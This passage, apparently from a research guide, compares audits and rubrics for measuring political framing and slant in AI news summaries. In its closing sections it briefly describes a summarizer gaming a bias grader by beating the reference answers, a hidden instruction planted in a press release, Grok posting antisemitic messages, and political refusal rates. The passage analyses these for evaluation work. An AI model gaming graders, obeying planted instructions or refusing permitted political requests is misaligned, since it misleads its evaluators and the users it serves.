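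The accuracy of those labels is also unclear. With no human labels to check against, Hoxha and Qirici compared theirs with the output of another automatic system, and the two agreed on 59 to 62 percent of articles, depending on the prompt. They also cite an experiment in which models rated the tone of identical phrases differently depending on which politician they were about. Replacing the politicians' names with invented ones reduced the problem, and a developer could do the same before asking a model to score a summary.

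### How well language models code frames

Language models can use context, so they should do better than word counts. Kunjar and colleagues tested this by asking models to apply the human codebook to 100 of the mpox articles, then comparing the answers with one human coder's final labels. The table shows kappa for some of the coders they tested. The frame column averages kappa across the seven frames, and the figures for people compare the two human coders with each other.

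| Coder | Is the article mainly about mpox? | Which frames does it contain? |
|---|---|---|
| Two people, before discussion | 0.82 | 0.57 |
| Two people, after discussion | 0.97 | 0.84 |
| Word-counting classifier | 0.90 | 0.28 |
| DeBERTa, a small model trained on labeled articles | 0.95 | 0.45 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, with instructions only | 0.81 | 0.46 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, with instructions only | 0.80 | 0.52 |
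| Claude Sonnet 4, with instructions only | 0.88 | 0.63 |

In the test by Kunjar and colleagues, the best model, Claude, did about as well as a careful person working alone from the codebook. Claude scored 0.63, while the two people reached 0.57 before they discussed their disagreements. Kunjar and colleagues conclude that people are better at this than models, but the human score of 0.84 comes from after that discussion, and one of the two people supplied the labels used for scoring the models. The 0.57 is therefore a fairer comparison. The Claude model tested dates from 2025 and is well behind current ones, so a developer should rerun the test before relying on these numbers.

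The average also hides large differences between frames. Claude's kappa was 0.95 for the frame about racial disparities and the name "monkeypox", and 0.88 for human-interest stories. It was 0.42 for a frame about how strongly the authorities should respond, which people had also found difficult (0.48 before discussion). But Claude also scored low, at 0.47, on sexual stigma and transmission, which people had found easier (0.66 before discussion). The much smaller DeBERTa reached 0.61 on that frame after training on labeled examples.

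Attempts to improve the models mostly failed. Training Llama on 400 labeled articles raised its average kappa from 0.46 to 0.48, and giving models human feedback on their answers made no significant difference. Both open models, Llama and GPT-OSS, also produced too many false positives. A grader with the same bias would penalize summaries for frames they don't contain.

Models were even less reliable at writing the codebook. Llama proposed 11 frames, which matched five of the seven that people had found. But when the researchers had the model label articles with its own codebook and then with the human one, the labels differed even for frames that sounded alike. A developer can use a model to suggest frames, but people should write the final definitions.

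### The Media Bias Detector

The largest recent system of this kind measures simpler properties than frames. *The Media Bias Detector* (Haider, Tohidi and colleagues, 2026) used OpenAI's GPT-4o to label more than 140,000 articles that ten major news publishers featured on their homepages in 2024. The model wrote a short analysis of each article, then scored the article's political lean from −5 (Democratic) to +5 (Republican) and its tone on a similar scale. It also labeled every sentence by type (such as fact, opinion or quotation), tone, and which party it mentioned.

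Haider and colleagues chose not to produce a bias score. They argue that measuring bias requires an unbiased article for comparison, and that none is usually available. Two readers who disagree about what a fair article would say may still agree that an article favors Republicans. This choice means the system can't detect false balance within an article.

Three doctoral students in communication scored 50 articles to check the model's scores. For lean, the students' scores had an average correlation of 0.76 with each other and 0.80 with the model's. For tone, the figures were 0.77 and 0.79. The model was therefore about as consistent with the students as they were with one another. Agreement was lower at the sentence level, where kappa for tone was 0.49 between people and 0.51 between people and the model.

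These results are good, but they don't show that a score of zero means neutral. The researchers chose articles to cover the whole range from strongly Democratic to strongly Republican, which makes a high correlation easier to reach than among ordinary reports. The correlation would also be the same if the model rated every article one point too Republican, but a developer who rewarded summaries for scoring zero would then be training the summarizer to lean slightly Democratic.

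The subject of a story can also affect its score. GPT-4o tended to rate articles that supported social justice movements as Democratic even when they neither praised nor criticized a party. An accurate summary of such an article would probably get the same rating, so it is safer to score the article and its summary with the same prompt and look at the difference.

Haider and colleagues did something similar with headlines, which are very short summaries. On average, headlines leaned more Republican than the articles beneath them, most noticeably in business news. This suggests that shortening a story can shift its political lean, although the reported validation covered articles and sentences, not headlines. The team also chose not to score the lean of individual sentences because the ratings seemed unreliable. Developers should be equally cautious about scoring the lean of a one-sentence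 summary.

The system's most useful feature for summaries is that it finds omissions. It groups articles about the same event, takes the sentences labeled "fact", and converts each one to a list of numbers so that sentences with similar meanings have similar lists. It then groups the similar sentences and writes one statement for each group. Researchers can see which outlets reported each statement and which left it out. For example, if five of six reports on the police shooting mention that it was the city's fourth this year, researchers can see which report omitted this.

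"Fact" here means only that a sentence has the form of a factual claim, which may be false. The method also leaves direct quotations out of its list of statements, because they have their own label. If the family's denial appears only as a quotation, the list will omit it. The system lists quotations and speakers separately, so a developer would have to use both lists.

### Which measures suit a short summary

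You can answer some questions about a summary from its text alone, but others require the article or other coverage of the event. The table applies several of these questions to the summary "A man who police say was armed died in an officer-involved shooting".

| Question | Text the coder needs | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Does it say who fired? | Summary | No |
| Does it put a human face on the story? | Summary | No |
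| Whose claim comes first? | Summary | The police's |
| Does it present a disputed claim as fact? | Summary and article | No, it attributes the gun to the police |
| Does it lean more than its source? | Summary and article | Depends on the article |
| Does it include one side's claim but omit the reply? | Summary and article | Yes, if the article reports the family's denial |
| Does it omit facts that most outlets report? | Summary and several articles | Yes, if most mention the yearly count |

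Even questions that can be answered from the summary alone are more informative when the article is checked too. A summary might omit who fired because the model left out the officer, or because the article never identified the shooter. The first omission is the model's error, but in the second case the model could name the shooter only by making up information.

Even a fair summary leaves out most of its article, so the number of omitted facts is a weak measure of neutrality. One-sided omissions matter more, such as including a police claim about a gun but not the family's reply. A coder can check for these by listing the article's disputed claims, pairing each with its reply, and checking whether the summary includes only one of the two.

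Comparing coverage across outlets suits a user who asks about an event, but not one who pastes in a single article. It also can't reveal a fact that every outlet omitted. For example, comparing American news reports from before the Gulf War would hardly have revealed that they left out the option of negotiating.

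## Testing how current models reframe the news

To audit a summarizer, researchers run it on many articles and compare the summaries with a baseline, usually the original articles or summaries that people wrote. Two large audits from 2026 measure different things against different baselines, so they can both be right even though their conclusions seem opposed. In one, large models frame the news more often than human writers do, and in the other, AI summaries are less slanted than the articles they summarize.

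### How often summaries contain a frame

Pastorino and Moosavi audited 15,499 one-sentence summaries that 27 systems wrote of BBC articles. That is too many for experts to read, so they used a jury of three OpenAI models (GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 nano). Each model labeled every summary "Framed" or "Not Framed", and they took the majority label. To check the jury, an expert in framing analysis labeled 320 of the summaries and consulted a second expert on the uncertain ones.

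The jury made mistakes in both directions. Experts agreed with 77.8 percent of its "Framed" labels, and they saw a frame in 16.3 percent of the summaries it had labeled "Not Framed". Pastorino and Moosavi use these two figures to correct the jury's results. Each "Framed" label counts as 0.778 of a framed summary, and each "Not Framed" label counts as 0.163. If the jury sees a frame in 60 percent of a system's summaries, the corrected rate is

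0.60 × 0.778 + 0.40 × 0.163 = 0.532, or 53.2 percent.

After this correction, every system's rate falls between 16.3 and 77.8 percent. A system that never framed anything would still get 16.3 percent, even if the jury made no mistakes about it. The correction also shrinks differences between systems, so a 20-point gap in the jury's labels becomes about 12 points.

The correction also applies the same two weights to every system, although a "Framed" label is less likely to be correct when a system rarely frames the news. Suppose a jury catches 80 percent of framed summaries and wrongly flags 20 percent of the rest. If half of all summaries are framed, the correct weights are 0.8 for flagged summaries and 0.2 for the others. A careful system might frame only 10 percent of its summaries. The jury would flag 26 percent of them, mostly by mistake, and the weights would turn this into a corrected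 rate of 35.6 percent. The correction is right on average but makes careful and careless systems look more alike than they are. A developer who wants to know how often one particular model frames the news needs expert labels for that model's own summaries.

Even with this compression, larger models such as GPT-4, Claude and Llama often framed more than the BBC's writers. Nearly all of them exceeded the writers' rate of about 53 percent on political news, and many exceeded the writers' 31 percent on health and science stories. Small, older models often scored below the writers, but Pastorino and Moosavi attribute this partly to bad writing, because a garbled sentence may not convey any interpretation. Rewarding low framing could therefore teach a model to write worse, unless the developer also rewards quality.

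### How browsers change slant

*AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (Xia, Batorski and colleagues, 2026) tested products that people already use. The researchers collected political articles from 15 American outlets, five each from the left, center and right. In February and March 2026, a script opened each article in Google Chrome, Microsoft Edge and Perplexity's Comet and asked the browser's built-in assistant for a summary. All three browsers produced valid summaries for 13,777 articles, for a total of 41,331 summaries.

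To check accuracy, a language model split each summary into sentences and compared each sentence with the article. On average, the article supported 82.8 percent of a summary's sentences, contradicted 2.5 percent, and did neither for the remaining 14.7 percent. Accuracy hardly differed between left, center and right outlets. A person checked 880 of the sentences and found invented claims in only nine.

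The most common error in that sample was misattribution, which accounted for 51 of the 163 inaccurate sentences. Summaries often merged "A said X" and "B said Y" into "A and B said X and Y". In a disputed story, this can favor one side. If police say a man had a gun and a neighbor says he ran, the summary "police and a neighbor say he was armed and ran" falsely implies that the neighbor confirmed the police claim about the gun.

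GPT-5.2 rated the slant of each article and summary on a five-point scale from very left to very right. Summaries were less slanted than the original for 28.3 percent of left-leaning articles and 33.3 percent of right-leaning ones, so about seven in ten slanted articles got summaries at least as slanted as the original. Of the neutral articles, 94.7 percent got a neutral summary. The sample had more neutral articles than slanted ones, so the raw counts are closer than these percentages suggest. On average, each browser produced about 1,650 summaries that reduced an article's slant and about 440 that added slant to a neutral article, a ratio of nearly four to one.

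Some of the reduction in slant may come from how it was measured. A judge that wrongly labels an article as slanted will often label its summary neutral, even if the summary kept the same framing. Only a small share of neutral articles gained slant, which suggests that such random errors do not explain much of the reduction. But a summary also gives the judge fewer words in which to notice slant. Scoring human-written summaries of the same length would show how much length affects the result.

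Xia and colleagues also scored each text as favorable, neutral or critical toward each party. The table shows how often a summary weakened the article's stance.

| Article's stance | Edge | Chrome | Comet | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favors Republicans | 53% | 40% | 31% | 41.2% |
| Criticizes Republicans | 24% | 24% | 20% | 22.6% |
| Favors Democrats | 37% | 38% | 30% | 34.9% |
| Criticizes Democrats | 37% | 33% | 30% | 33.3% |

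Praise of Republicans faded almost twice as often as criticism of them, while the two rates for Democrats were nearly equal. To find out why, Xia and colleagues read 20 of the articles and their 60 summaries. Favorable articles often conveyed their support through positive wording, selective emphasis or one-sided quotation, which summaries easily lose. In critical articles, the criticism was more often the main content, so summaries had to keep it. That would explain the gap for Republicans but not why there was almost none for Democrats. The researchers note that criticism of Democrats was often a side theme in articles mainly about the merits of Republicans, and summaries tend to drop side themes. Of the articles that criticized Democrats, 27 percent also favored Republicans, while only 14 percent of those that criticized Republicans also favored Democrats.

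This explanation is plausible, but five articles of each kind are weak evidence for it. It also doesn't fully account for Edge, which reduced slant in 53 percent of right-leaning articles and 34 percent of left-leaning ones. Chrome and Comet treated the two about equally. In one case, Comet's summary said an article argued that it was misleading to blame Trump for something, while Edge's said the article discussed whether Trump was responsible. Edge's version sounds more neutral but misreports an argument as an open question. Edge usually introduced its summaries as "clear, concise", but it replaced "concise" with "neutral" for 6.6 percent of articles that favored Republicans and 1.9 percent of those that favored Democrats. Xia and colleagues conclude that Edge may really treat pro-Republican articles differently.

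Even so, readers of the summaries would not necessarily see harsher coverage of Republicans overall. The sample had 4,203 articles critical of Republicans and only 835 favorable ones, so softening criticism at a lower rate than praise still removed more criticism. Critical texts outnumbered favorable ones by 3,368 among the articles and by 2,901 among Edge's summaries. By this count, Edge made coverage less hostile to Republicans. But the ratio of critical to favorable texts rose from about five to one in the articles to about seven to one in Edge's summaries, which suggests more hostile coverage. A developer should decide which comparison matters before looking at the results.

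### Why the two audits seem to disagree

The main reason is that a summary can drop the article's slant and still have a frame, like the "growing scandal" over meat. If a browser summarized the congestion-charge column as "A growing row over a driving charge threatens to divide the city", the columnist's opposition would be gone, but Pastorino and Moosavi's jury would probably still label the summary "Framed".

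Xia and colleagues found signs of this in their data. Although summaries usually expressed less anger than the articles, 11.7 percent of articles that expressed no fear got summaries that did. The researchers read 70 articles for which the summaries from all three browsers had added fear. The summaries had often condensed a long, hedged discussion into a blunt claim or used words such as "flashpoint". One article began by reporting that a fire was under control and then explained how it started, but its summaries began with the fire breaking out. They kept the facts and gained no political slant, but the new order made the event sound more alarming.

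The baselines also differ. Xia and colleagues compare a summary with its article, which may be a fierce opinion column, while Pastorino and Moosavi compare it with a sentence by a BBC writer. A summary can be calmer than the column and still more dramatic than the BBC sentence. The studies also cover different systems. The framing audit covers models from GPT-2 to the GPT-4 and Claude 3 generation, while the browser audit covers products as they were in early 2026. Neither study shows how often current browsers frame the news, but experts could estimate this by applying the framing labels to a sample of the browser summaries.

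### When the result depends on the judge

The results of two other audits are harder to reconcile. Huang and colleagues gave 13 open models groups of articles about the same event, drawn from a collection of 181 events. In one test, each group had equal numbers of left, center and right articles, so a summary that reflected its sources would be a third of each. Their classifier labeled only 4 to 22 percent of the content as center, depending on the model. It labeled 66 percent of the content from Google's Gemma 3 27B as right-leaning and 54 percent of the content from the smallest Qwen 2.5 model as left-leaning.

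*Left, Right, or Center?* (Kennedy, Parker and colleagues, 2026) reports a pull toward the center instead. Nine models summarized 1,000 articles, again balanced between left, center and right. Each model wrote a faithful, a centrist, a left-leaning and a right-leaning summary of each article, and Gemini 3 Pro then labeled the summaries. When the models were told to lean right, Gemini labeled 83 percent of Grok 4's summaries as right, but only 61 percent of Claude Sonnet 4.5's and 32 percent of DeepSeek V3.2's. It labeled most of the others "center". The paper calls this "center-collapse" and suggests that cautious safety training may cause it.

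So "center" ratings are rare in one study and dominant in the other. The tasks and most of the models differ, but the judges are at least as likely a cause. Huang and colleagues used a small classifier trained to recognize political leaning in news, while Kennedy and colleagues used a large model that itself tends to answer "center".

Kennedy and colleagues also tested Gemini on 12,000 full articles with known labels, which makes it possible to estimate how much of the collapse comes from the judge. Gemini's kappa was 0.205. With three equally common labels, that means it was right about 47 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for guessing. For the faithful summaries by the five commercial models, its label matched the source's label 41 to 44 percent of the time. Most of the mismatch was therefore present before summarization, which seems to have lowered agreement by only a few percentage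 points. Many of the original articles may not lean strongly enough for a reader to tell. A developer should always run the judge on the source articles first, to avoid blaming the summarizer for the judge's errors.

Huang and colleagues also used measures that don't depend on sorting text into left, center and right. Of the four prompts they tried that asked for fairness, the one with step-by-step instructions improved these measures most consistently. But in all three model families, prompting for fairness led the summaries to mention fewer of the people and organizations in the articles. None of the prompts did much to bring the summaries' sentiment toward the main people and organizations closer to the articles'. Having the largest model in each family pick the fairest summary helped on some measures for some families and made others worse. Medium-sized models did best overall, so a developer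 can't assume that a bigger model will be fairer.

### Changing only the outlet's name

Left-leaning and right-leaning articles differ in much more than their politics, which makes it hard to tell whether a model treats the two sides differently. *Measuring and Mitigating Media Outlet Name Bias in Large Language Models* (Park and Kim, 2025) avoided this problem by keeping the article the same and changing only the outlet named in the prompt. The prompt might attribute the same text to HuffPost, the BBC or Breitbart.

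When rating an article's political leaning, all six main models moved their ratings toward the named outlet's reputation. Invented names such as "Freedom Sentinel" also affected the ratings, so the models responded to how a name sounded as well as to what they had learned about real outlets. A developer who uses a model to grade slant should therefore remove the outlet's name from the article first.

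The effect on summaries is less clear. In one example, Gemma 2 summarized an article about a speech by Barack Obama. The summary used the phrase "cast Trump as a threat" when HuffPost was the named source. It used "painted" instead of "cast" when the source was the BBC, and left out the remark when it was Breitbart. Park and Kim also measured how summaries of 450 articles portrayed people and organizations. Naming an outlet changed the share portrayed negatively by an average of 16 percentage points for Mistral Small, the most affected of five models.

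That average ignores the direction of the change, though. Because the models pick their words partly at random, even two summaries written from an identical prompt would differ, and you would have to subtract this variation to isolate the effect of the name.

When Park and Kim scored the political leaning of the summaries, only Gemma's moved from left to right as the named outlet did. The other four models' summaries scored furthest left when the named outlet was centrist. Five human readers compared the three versions of ten articles and saw a difference in leaning in 34 of the 50 comparisons. But for one article, three of the five thought the version attributed to a right-leaning outlet was the most left-wing. These results don't show that naming an outlet consistently shifts a summary toward that outlet's politics.

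The browser audit offers weak evidence of such a pull. Among neutral articles from right-leaning outlets, 9 percent got right-leaning summaries and 1 percent got left-leaning ones. Among neutral articles from left-leaning outlets, 6 percent got left-leaning summaries and almost none got right-leaning ones. But the two groups contained different articles, and some may have had a slight slant that the judge missed the first time. Giving each browser the same article under two outlet names would show whether the name affects the summary.

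### Journalists as judges

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) is a study by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC. In May and June 2025, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, asking the assistants to use their own reporting where possible. Journalists at each broadcaster then rated the answers, 2,709 in all.

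Forty-five percent of the answers had at least one significant problem. Sourcing problems were the most common, at 31 percent, followed by accuracy problems at 20 percent and missing context at 14 percent. Gemini's rate was 76 percent, mostly because of its sourcing. The BBC had run a similar test a few months earlier, and its figure for significant problems fell from 51 to 37 percent between the two rounds.

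One of the criteria, editorialization, is close to the test a neutral summarizer needs. An assistant editorializes if it adds words that are not in the cited source and imply a point of view or a value judgment. The journalists applied this to answers that drew on their own organization's reporting, and looked for opinions that the assistant had wrongly attributed to them. The criterion is easy to apply because a rater only has to compare the answer with its source. For example, an answer editorializes if it says that the council "forced through" a congestion charge when the report says that the council "approved" it.

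The same comparison misses bias that an answer inherits from its source. If the report said "forced through", an assistant that repeated the phrase would not count as editorializing. The criterion also doesn't cover omissions. The EBU and BBC handle some of these cases with two other criteria: whether the answer separates opinion from fact, and whether it gives enough context and relevant perspectives for a reader who doesn't know the subject. An answer that gave only the police account of a shooting could pass on editorialization and fail on context.

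Answers often had significant problems when the question was disputed or the story was developing quickly. Excluding sourcing problems, 40 percent of the answers to "Is Viktor Orbán a dictator?" had a significant problem, compared with 9 percent for a question about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. The figure was 47 percent for a question about the death toll of the earthquake in Myanmar, where the facts kept changing but few people disagreed about how to interpret them.

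These results look much worse than the browser audit's 82.8 percent accuracy. One reason is that the assistants had to find their own sources, whereas the browsers already had the article open. Another is that the EBU and BBC count answers with a fault anywhere, while Xia and colleagues score each sentence separately. Only 42 percent of Comet's summaries and 12 percent of Chrome's were accurate in every sentence. The broadcasters found some problem, significant or not, in 81 percent of answers, which is not far from the browser results counted the same way. The raters also worked for organizations that want more control over how AI companies use their reporting, so a repeat with independent raters would be valuable.

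### Undoing a known frame

All these audits depend on a judge's view of how framed or slanted a text is. *Recognizing Is Not Reversing* (Liu, 2026) instead added frames deliberately and tested whether models could remove them. A model rewrote 60 short news articles without changing their facts and recorded every edit. It added evaluative words to some versions, changed the grammatical subject or made one person's statements more prominent in others, and reordered the information in the rest. It applied each of these three kinds of framing at three strengths, producing 540 versions.

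DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen-Plus and Kimi-K2.6 then read each version without seeing the original. They had to say what kind of frame it contained and whom it favored, then use that diagnosis to rewrite it with as little framing as possible. The rewrites scored about 0.84 out of 1 for keeping the facts, but they reversed only 4.4 to 6.8 percent of the recorded edits. The table shows the share reversed for each kind.

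| Kind of edit | DeepSeek | Qwen | Kimi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluative words | 4.7% | 7.8% | 4.1% |
| Who acts or speaks | 6.1% | 7.8% | 9.1% |
| Order of information | 1.2% | 2.5% | 3.8% |

Models reversed slightly more edits when they correctly identified both the kind of frame and its direction (7.1 percent, compared with 4.9 percent otherwise). Identifying the frame may not have caused even this small gain, because strong frames were easier both to recognize and to reverse. Kimi recognized frames best but also reported one in 75 percent of the unaltered articles. On the strongest frames, turning on extended reasoning made all three models worse at recognizing the frame and had no consistent effect on how many edits they reversed.

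The scoring is strict, however. Suppose the original sentence was "The council approved the charge" and the altered version was "The council rammed through the charge." A model that wrote "The council voted for the charge" would have removed the judgment without restoring the original verb. Liu told the models they didn't need to recover the exact wording, but doesn't explain how the score treats such a case.

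The test is even harsher on order. Eight facts can be arranged in 40,320 ways, and a model that moves a loaded fact out of the opening sentence has no way to recover its original position. The original order is also just one writer's choice of emphasis, so an article can be neutral without restoring it. The score for facts is similarly flawed because it depends on matching words and numbers. A faithful paraphrase can lose points, so a score of 0.84 doesn't mean that 16 percent of the facts disappeared.

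Models look much better at removing frames when they don't have to restore an original. The best prompt in *Neutralizing the Narrative* removed all the bias from nearly half of the extremely biased paragraphs. The two studies used different articles and models, so their figures aren't directly comparable, but the gap suggests that Liu's 4 to 7 percent understates how often a rewrite becomes more neutral.

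Strict scoring doesn't explain every failure, though. In one of Liu's examples, DeepSeek recognized that the order of information favored someone but kept that order in its rewrite. A fairer score would separate edits the model left in place from those it replaced with something new, and readers would judge whether the replacements were neutral.

The order of claims would still need a separate check. For short summaries, a developer can record whose claim comes first and see whether one side's claims come first more often across many stories.

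## How AI companies write neutrality into rubrics

OpenAI and Anthropic have each published a rule on political neutrality and a test that scores models against it. Both tests grade answers to political questions and requests, not summaries of news articles. A developer training a model to summarize news can still borrow a lot from them, but has to change the text given to the grader and what the grader compares.

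### OpenAI's objectivity rule

The Model Spec is OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. Its 2025 versions include a rule, "Assume an objective point of view", under which the model should use neutral language, keep loaded terms inside quotations or attributed statements, and give each significant view attention according to how well supported it is. The rule combines the removal and proportion targets.

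A related rule forbids the model from steering users toward its own agenda. Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI’s New Model Spec Update* describes it as a ban on selectively emphasizing or omitting key perspectives. For example, a model asked about climate policy should cover both economic and environmental arguments. For summaries, the developer would have to limit the ban to one-sided omissions, such as leaving out the reply to a disputed claim.

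In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) ranks instructions at five levels: root, system, developer, user and guideline. The objectivity rule is at the user level, so users and outside developers can override it, but only by asking explicitly. They can't override the root and system levels at all, whereas context alone can override a guideline. For instance, a request to talk like a realistic pirate lifts the guideline against swearing, even if the user never mentions swearing.

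The newest version dates from October 29, 2026. It reorganizes the guidance around five values, the first of which is faithfulness to human intent, according to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. 林 reports in *OpenAI 更新 GPT 模型行為準則 聚焦五大核心價值提升 AI 倫理* (2026) that objectivity remains a strong default. Users and developers can explicitly ask for a particular viewpoint, but the model shouldn't adopt one by guessing what they would like. For example, if someone has spent the week complaining to a chatbot about parking fines and then asks for a summary of the congestion-charge column, they should get the same account of the dispute as a keen cyclist would.

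According to *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the new version also tells the model to use what it knows about a user without overgeneralizing. The two instructions are compatible if the model uses its memory of a user to decide how long a summary should be or how much background to give, but not whose claims to include.

According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, an earlier update in August 2026 clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises. This matters for summaries because a request can already frame the issue. If a user writes "Summarize how the charge destroyed the center's shops", the summary shouldn't accept that claim just because the request assumes it.

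Mowshowitz finds the new Spec similar to the old one overall, but complains that many of its new examples have obvious answers and so don't show what to do in hard cases. A rubric for summaries can have the same problem. An example in which the summarizer calls a politician a crook would teach a grader very little, since any grader would already penalize it. The two police summaries would be more useful because both are accurate and neither contains an insult.

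Under the Spec, text inside a quoted document or web page also has no authority by default, so a model summarizing a press release should ignore a hidden instruction to describe the council's plan favorably. This rule doesn't stop the model from copying a loaded verb like "forced through" from an article, because the verb isn't an instruction.

### OpenAI's five axes

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes how the company turned its objectivity rule into a metric. OpenAI wrote about 500 questions on 100 topics, drawn from American party platforms (such as immigration) and cultural disputes (such as parenting). Each topic has five questions: one neutral, one mildly liberal, one mildly conservative, and an emotionally charged one from each side. On immigration, the neutral question asks what role the border plays in security, humanitarian concerns and economic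 interests. The charged conservative question begins "Our country is being invaded, and we're losing control", and the charged liberal one asks why the country funds "racist border militarization".

OpenAI also wrote reference answers that illustrate the objectivity standard. It then studied its models' answers to the questions and identified five kinds of bias, which it calls axes. The invented examples in the table show how a model might fail on each axis if a user asked "Why is the council punishing drivers?"

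| Axis | What the grader penalizes | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| User invalidation | Dismissing the user's viewpoint in political terms, beyond factual disagreement | "Your so-called 'punishment' is ordinary traffic policy." |
| User escalation | Repeating and amplifying the political stance in the question | "The council's war on drivers is a disgrace." |
| Personal political expression | Presenting a political opinion as the model's own | "I think the charge is unfair." |
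| Asymmetric coverage | Emphasizing one perspective or omitting others when several are legitimate and the user hasn't asked for one side | The answer covers lost trade but not traffic or buses. |
| Political refusal | Declining to answer a political question without a valid reason under the Model Spec | "I can't discuss local politics." |

The grader was another OpenAI model, GPT-5 thinking. It listed the problems on each axis, scored the axis, and then gave a final score from 0 to 1, where 0 means no bias. OpenAI has published only a simplified version of the grader's instructions, which doesn't explain how to combine the five scores. If the final score is an average, a model can offset a bad score for coverage by never refusing, but it can't if the final score is the worst of the five.

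The models did well by this measure. The highest scores OpenAI reports for its older models are 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30 percent lower than their predecessors. When bias appeared, it was usually personal opinion, asymmetric coverage or escalation. These scores are now historical, since OpenAI removed GPT-4o and GPT-5 from ChatGPT in February 2026 and scheduled o3's removal for August.

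Even the reference answers did not score zero. OpenAI attributes this to a strict rubric, but it matters to anyone who wants to use such a grader for training. Suppose the reference answers average 0.03. A model whose score falls from 0.10 to 0.03 has probably become more objective. If further training lowers its score to 0.01, it is scoring better than the examples that define objectivity, and it may have done so by learning to produce whatever this particular grader rates well. A developer should therefore score the reference summaries first and be suspicious of any model that scores better than they do.

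OpenAI also applied its method to a sample of real ChatGPT traffic and estimated that fewer than 0.01 percent of responses showed signs of political bias. Most of that traffic is not political, so the rate among political responses could be much higher. If one response in 100 were political, for example, 0.01 percent of all responses would be 1 percent of the political ones. The rate for news summaries would have to be estimated separately.

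Charged liberal questions also reduced the models' objectivity more than charged conservative ones did. This could be a property of the models, but the five questions on a topic differ in more than slant, and some may be harder to answer objectively. In one set, the neutral question is "Are young moms happy?", while the charged liberal question is about stripping women of basic rights. A test of summaries can avoid this problem by keeping the article the same and changing only the wording of the request.

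The evaluation also leaves out behavior tied to web search, because separate systems find and select the sources. That's a reasonable limit for a test of how a model talks about politics, but it means a model could score well even if it tends to base its news answers on a single hostile column.

### Anthropic's constitution and paired prompts

In January 2026, Anthropic published what it calls a constitution, which describes the character and values it wants its Claude models to have. The passage on politics compares Claude to a judge, a mediator or a civil servant, who has to serve people with opposing views. By default, Claude should offer balanced information on contested questions, prefer neutral terms to loaded ones, and not volunteer opinions on divisive issues. This reticence applies mainly where informed people disagree because their values differ or the evidence is ambiguous. Where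 the evidence is clear, Claude should say so, even if some people won't like it.

In effect, the constitution sets a proportion target for factual questions and a balance target for questions of value. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's Spec consists of rules of action, whereas the constitution emphasizes character. Rules are easier to turn into a rubric. A grader can check whether a summary uses neutral terms, but a developer would first have to spell out what it means to summarize an article as a civil servant would.

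Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) gives a more concrete list of ideal behaviors. The most useful one for summaries is passing the "Ideological Turing Test", which means describing each side's views in a way that side would recognize and support. A developer could test a summary of the congestion-charge column by asking people who agree with the columnist whether it states their case properly. Anthropic puts instructions based on the list in Claude's system prompt, the text the model receives before every conversation on Claude.ai, and also trains Claude to have related character traits.

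To measure the result, Anthropic uses a method called Paired Prompts. It sends a model two requests on the same political topic from opposing sides, for instance one for an essay defending Democratic healthcare policy and one for an essay defending Republican policy. The 2025 version has 1,350 pairs across 150 topics and nine types of task, including persuasive essays, stories, jokes and evaluations of evidence. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then graded the responses on three criteria:

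- Even-handedness is whether the model helps both sides with similar depth, engagement and strength of evidence. Three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would get a low score.
- Opposing perspectives is whether a response acknowledges the other side, for example with a sentence that begins "however".
- Refusals is whether the model declines to help.

The table shows the November 2025 results for the four models with published figures on all three. Newer models have since replaced them.

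| Model | Even-handedness | Opposing perspectives | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 96% | 34% | Near zero |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | 46% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | 35% | 3% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | 31% | 9% |

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest for even-handedness, at 97 percent, and GPT-5 scored 89 percent. Anthropic treats the top four models as roughly equal, and using GPT-5 as the grader produced broadly similar results.

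The Claude models ran with a system prompt that told them to be even-handed, while GPT-5 and Gemini ran without a system prompt. Anthropic acknowledges that system prompts can make an appreciable difference, so GPT-5's lower score may be partly due to not having one. But Gemini also had no system prompt and scored highest, so a model can score well without one.

The three criteria also measure different things. A model can acknowledge opposing views in every response and still write a better essay for one side. Llama's responses, for example, acknowledged opposing views almost as often as Grok's but were far less even-handed.

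An even-handedness score doesn't show which side a model favors. Opus 4.1 scored 95 percent on 1,350 pairs. If that is the share of pairs that passed, about 68 failed. A model that treated conservatives worse in all 68 would get the same score as one that treated each side worse in 34, although only the first consistently favors one side. OpenAI's scale from 0 to 1 has the same limitation. For summaries, a developer should record which side each failure favors and report a total for each side.

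Anthropic also acknowledges that the test's topics are mostly American, that every pair counts equally however much the public cares about the topic, and that the test covers only the first response in a conversation. The last limit matters less for news summaries, since many users will read one summary and ask nothing further.

### What Google, xAI and Meta have published

The other large American developers have published less about how they measure neutrality. Google's guidelines for its Gemini app say that answers on political subjects shouldn't take a side unless the user asks for a particular viewpoint. This rule is close to OpenAI's, but the guidelines don't include a scoring method.

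When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, it reported that the model refused fewer than 2 percent of questions on debated political and social topics, and that it refused one side's version of a question but not the other's less than 1 percent of the time. Anthropic found a higher refusal rate, 9 percent, for Llama 4 Maverick, but it used different prompts, and a model that answers a question about abortion might still refuse to write a persuasive essay or a joke about it. Refusal rates also don't measure whether the answers a model does give are even-handed. Llama complied with most of Anthropic's requests but failed on even-handedness in about a third of the prompt pairs.

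xAI, the developer of Grok, has published its system prompts instead of a rubric. In July 2025, the prompt told Grok to look for sources representing all parties and to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased. It also told Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. xAI removed this last instruction after Grok posted antisemitic messages. The assumption about the media would be a poor instruction for a summarizer. It might make a chatbot more careful about repeating a columnist's opinions as fact, but it could also lead the chatbot to correct the article when the user only wanted to know what it argued.

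### US rules for federal purchasing

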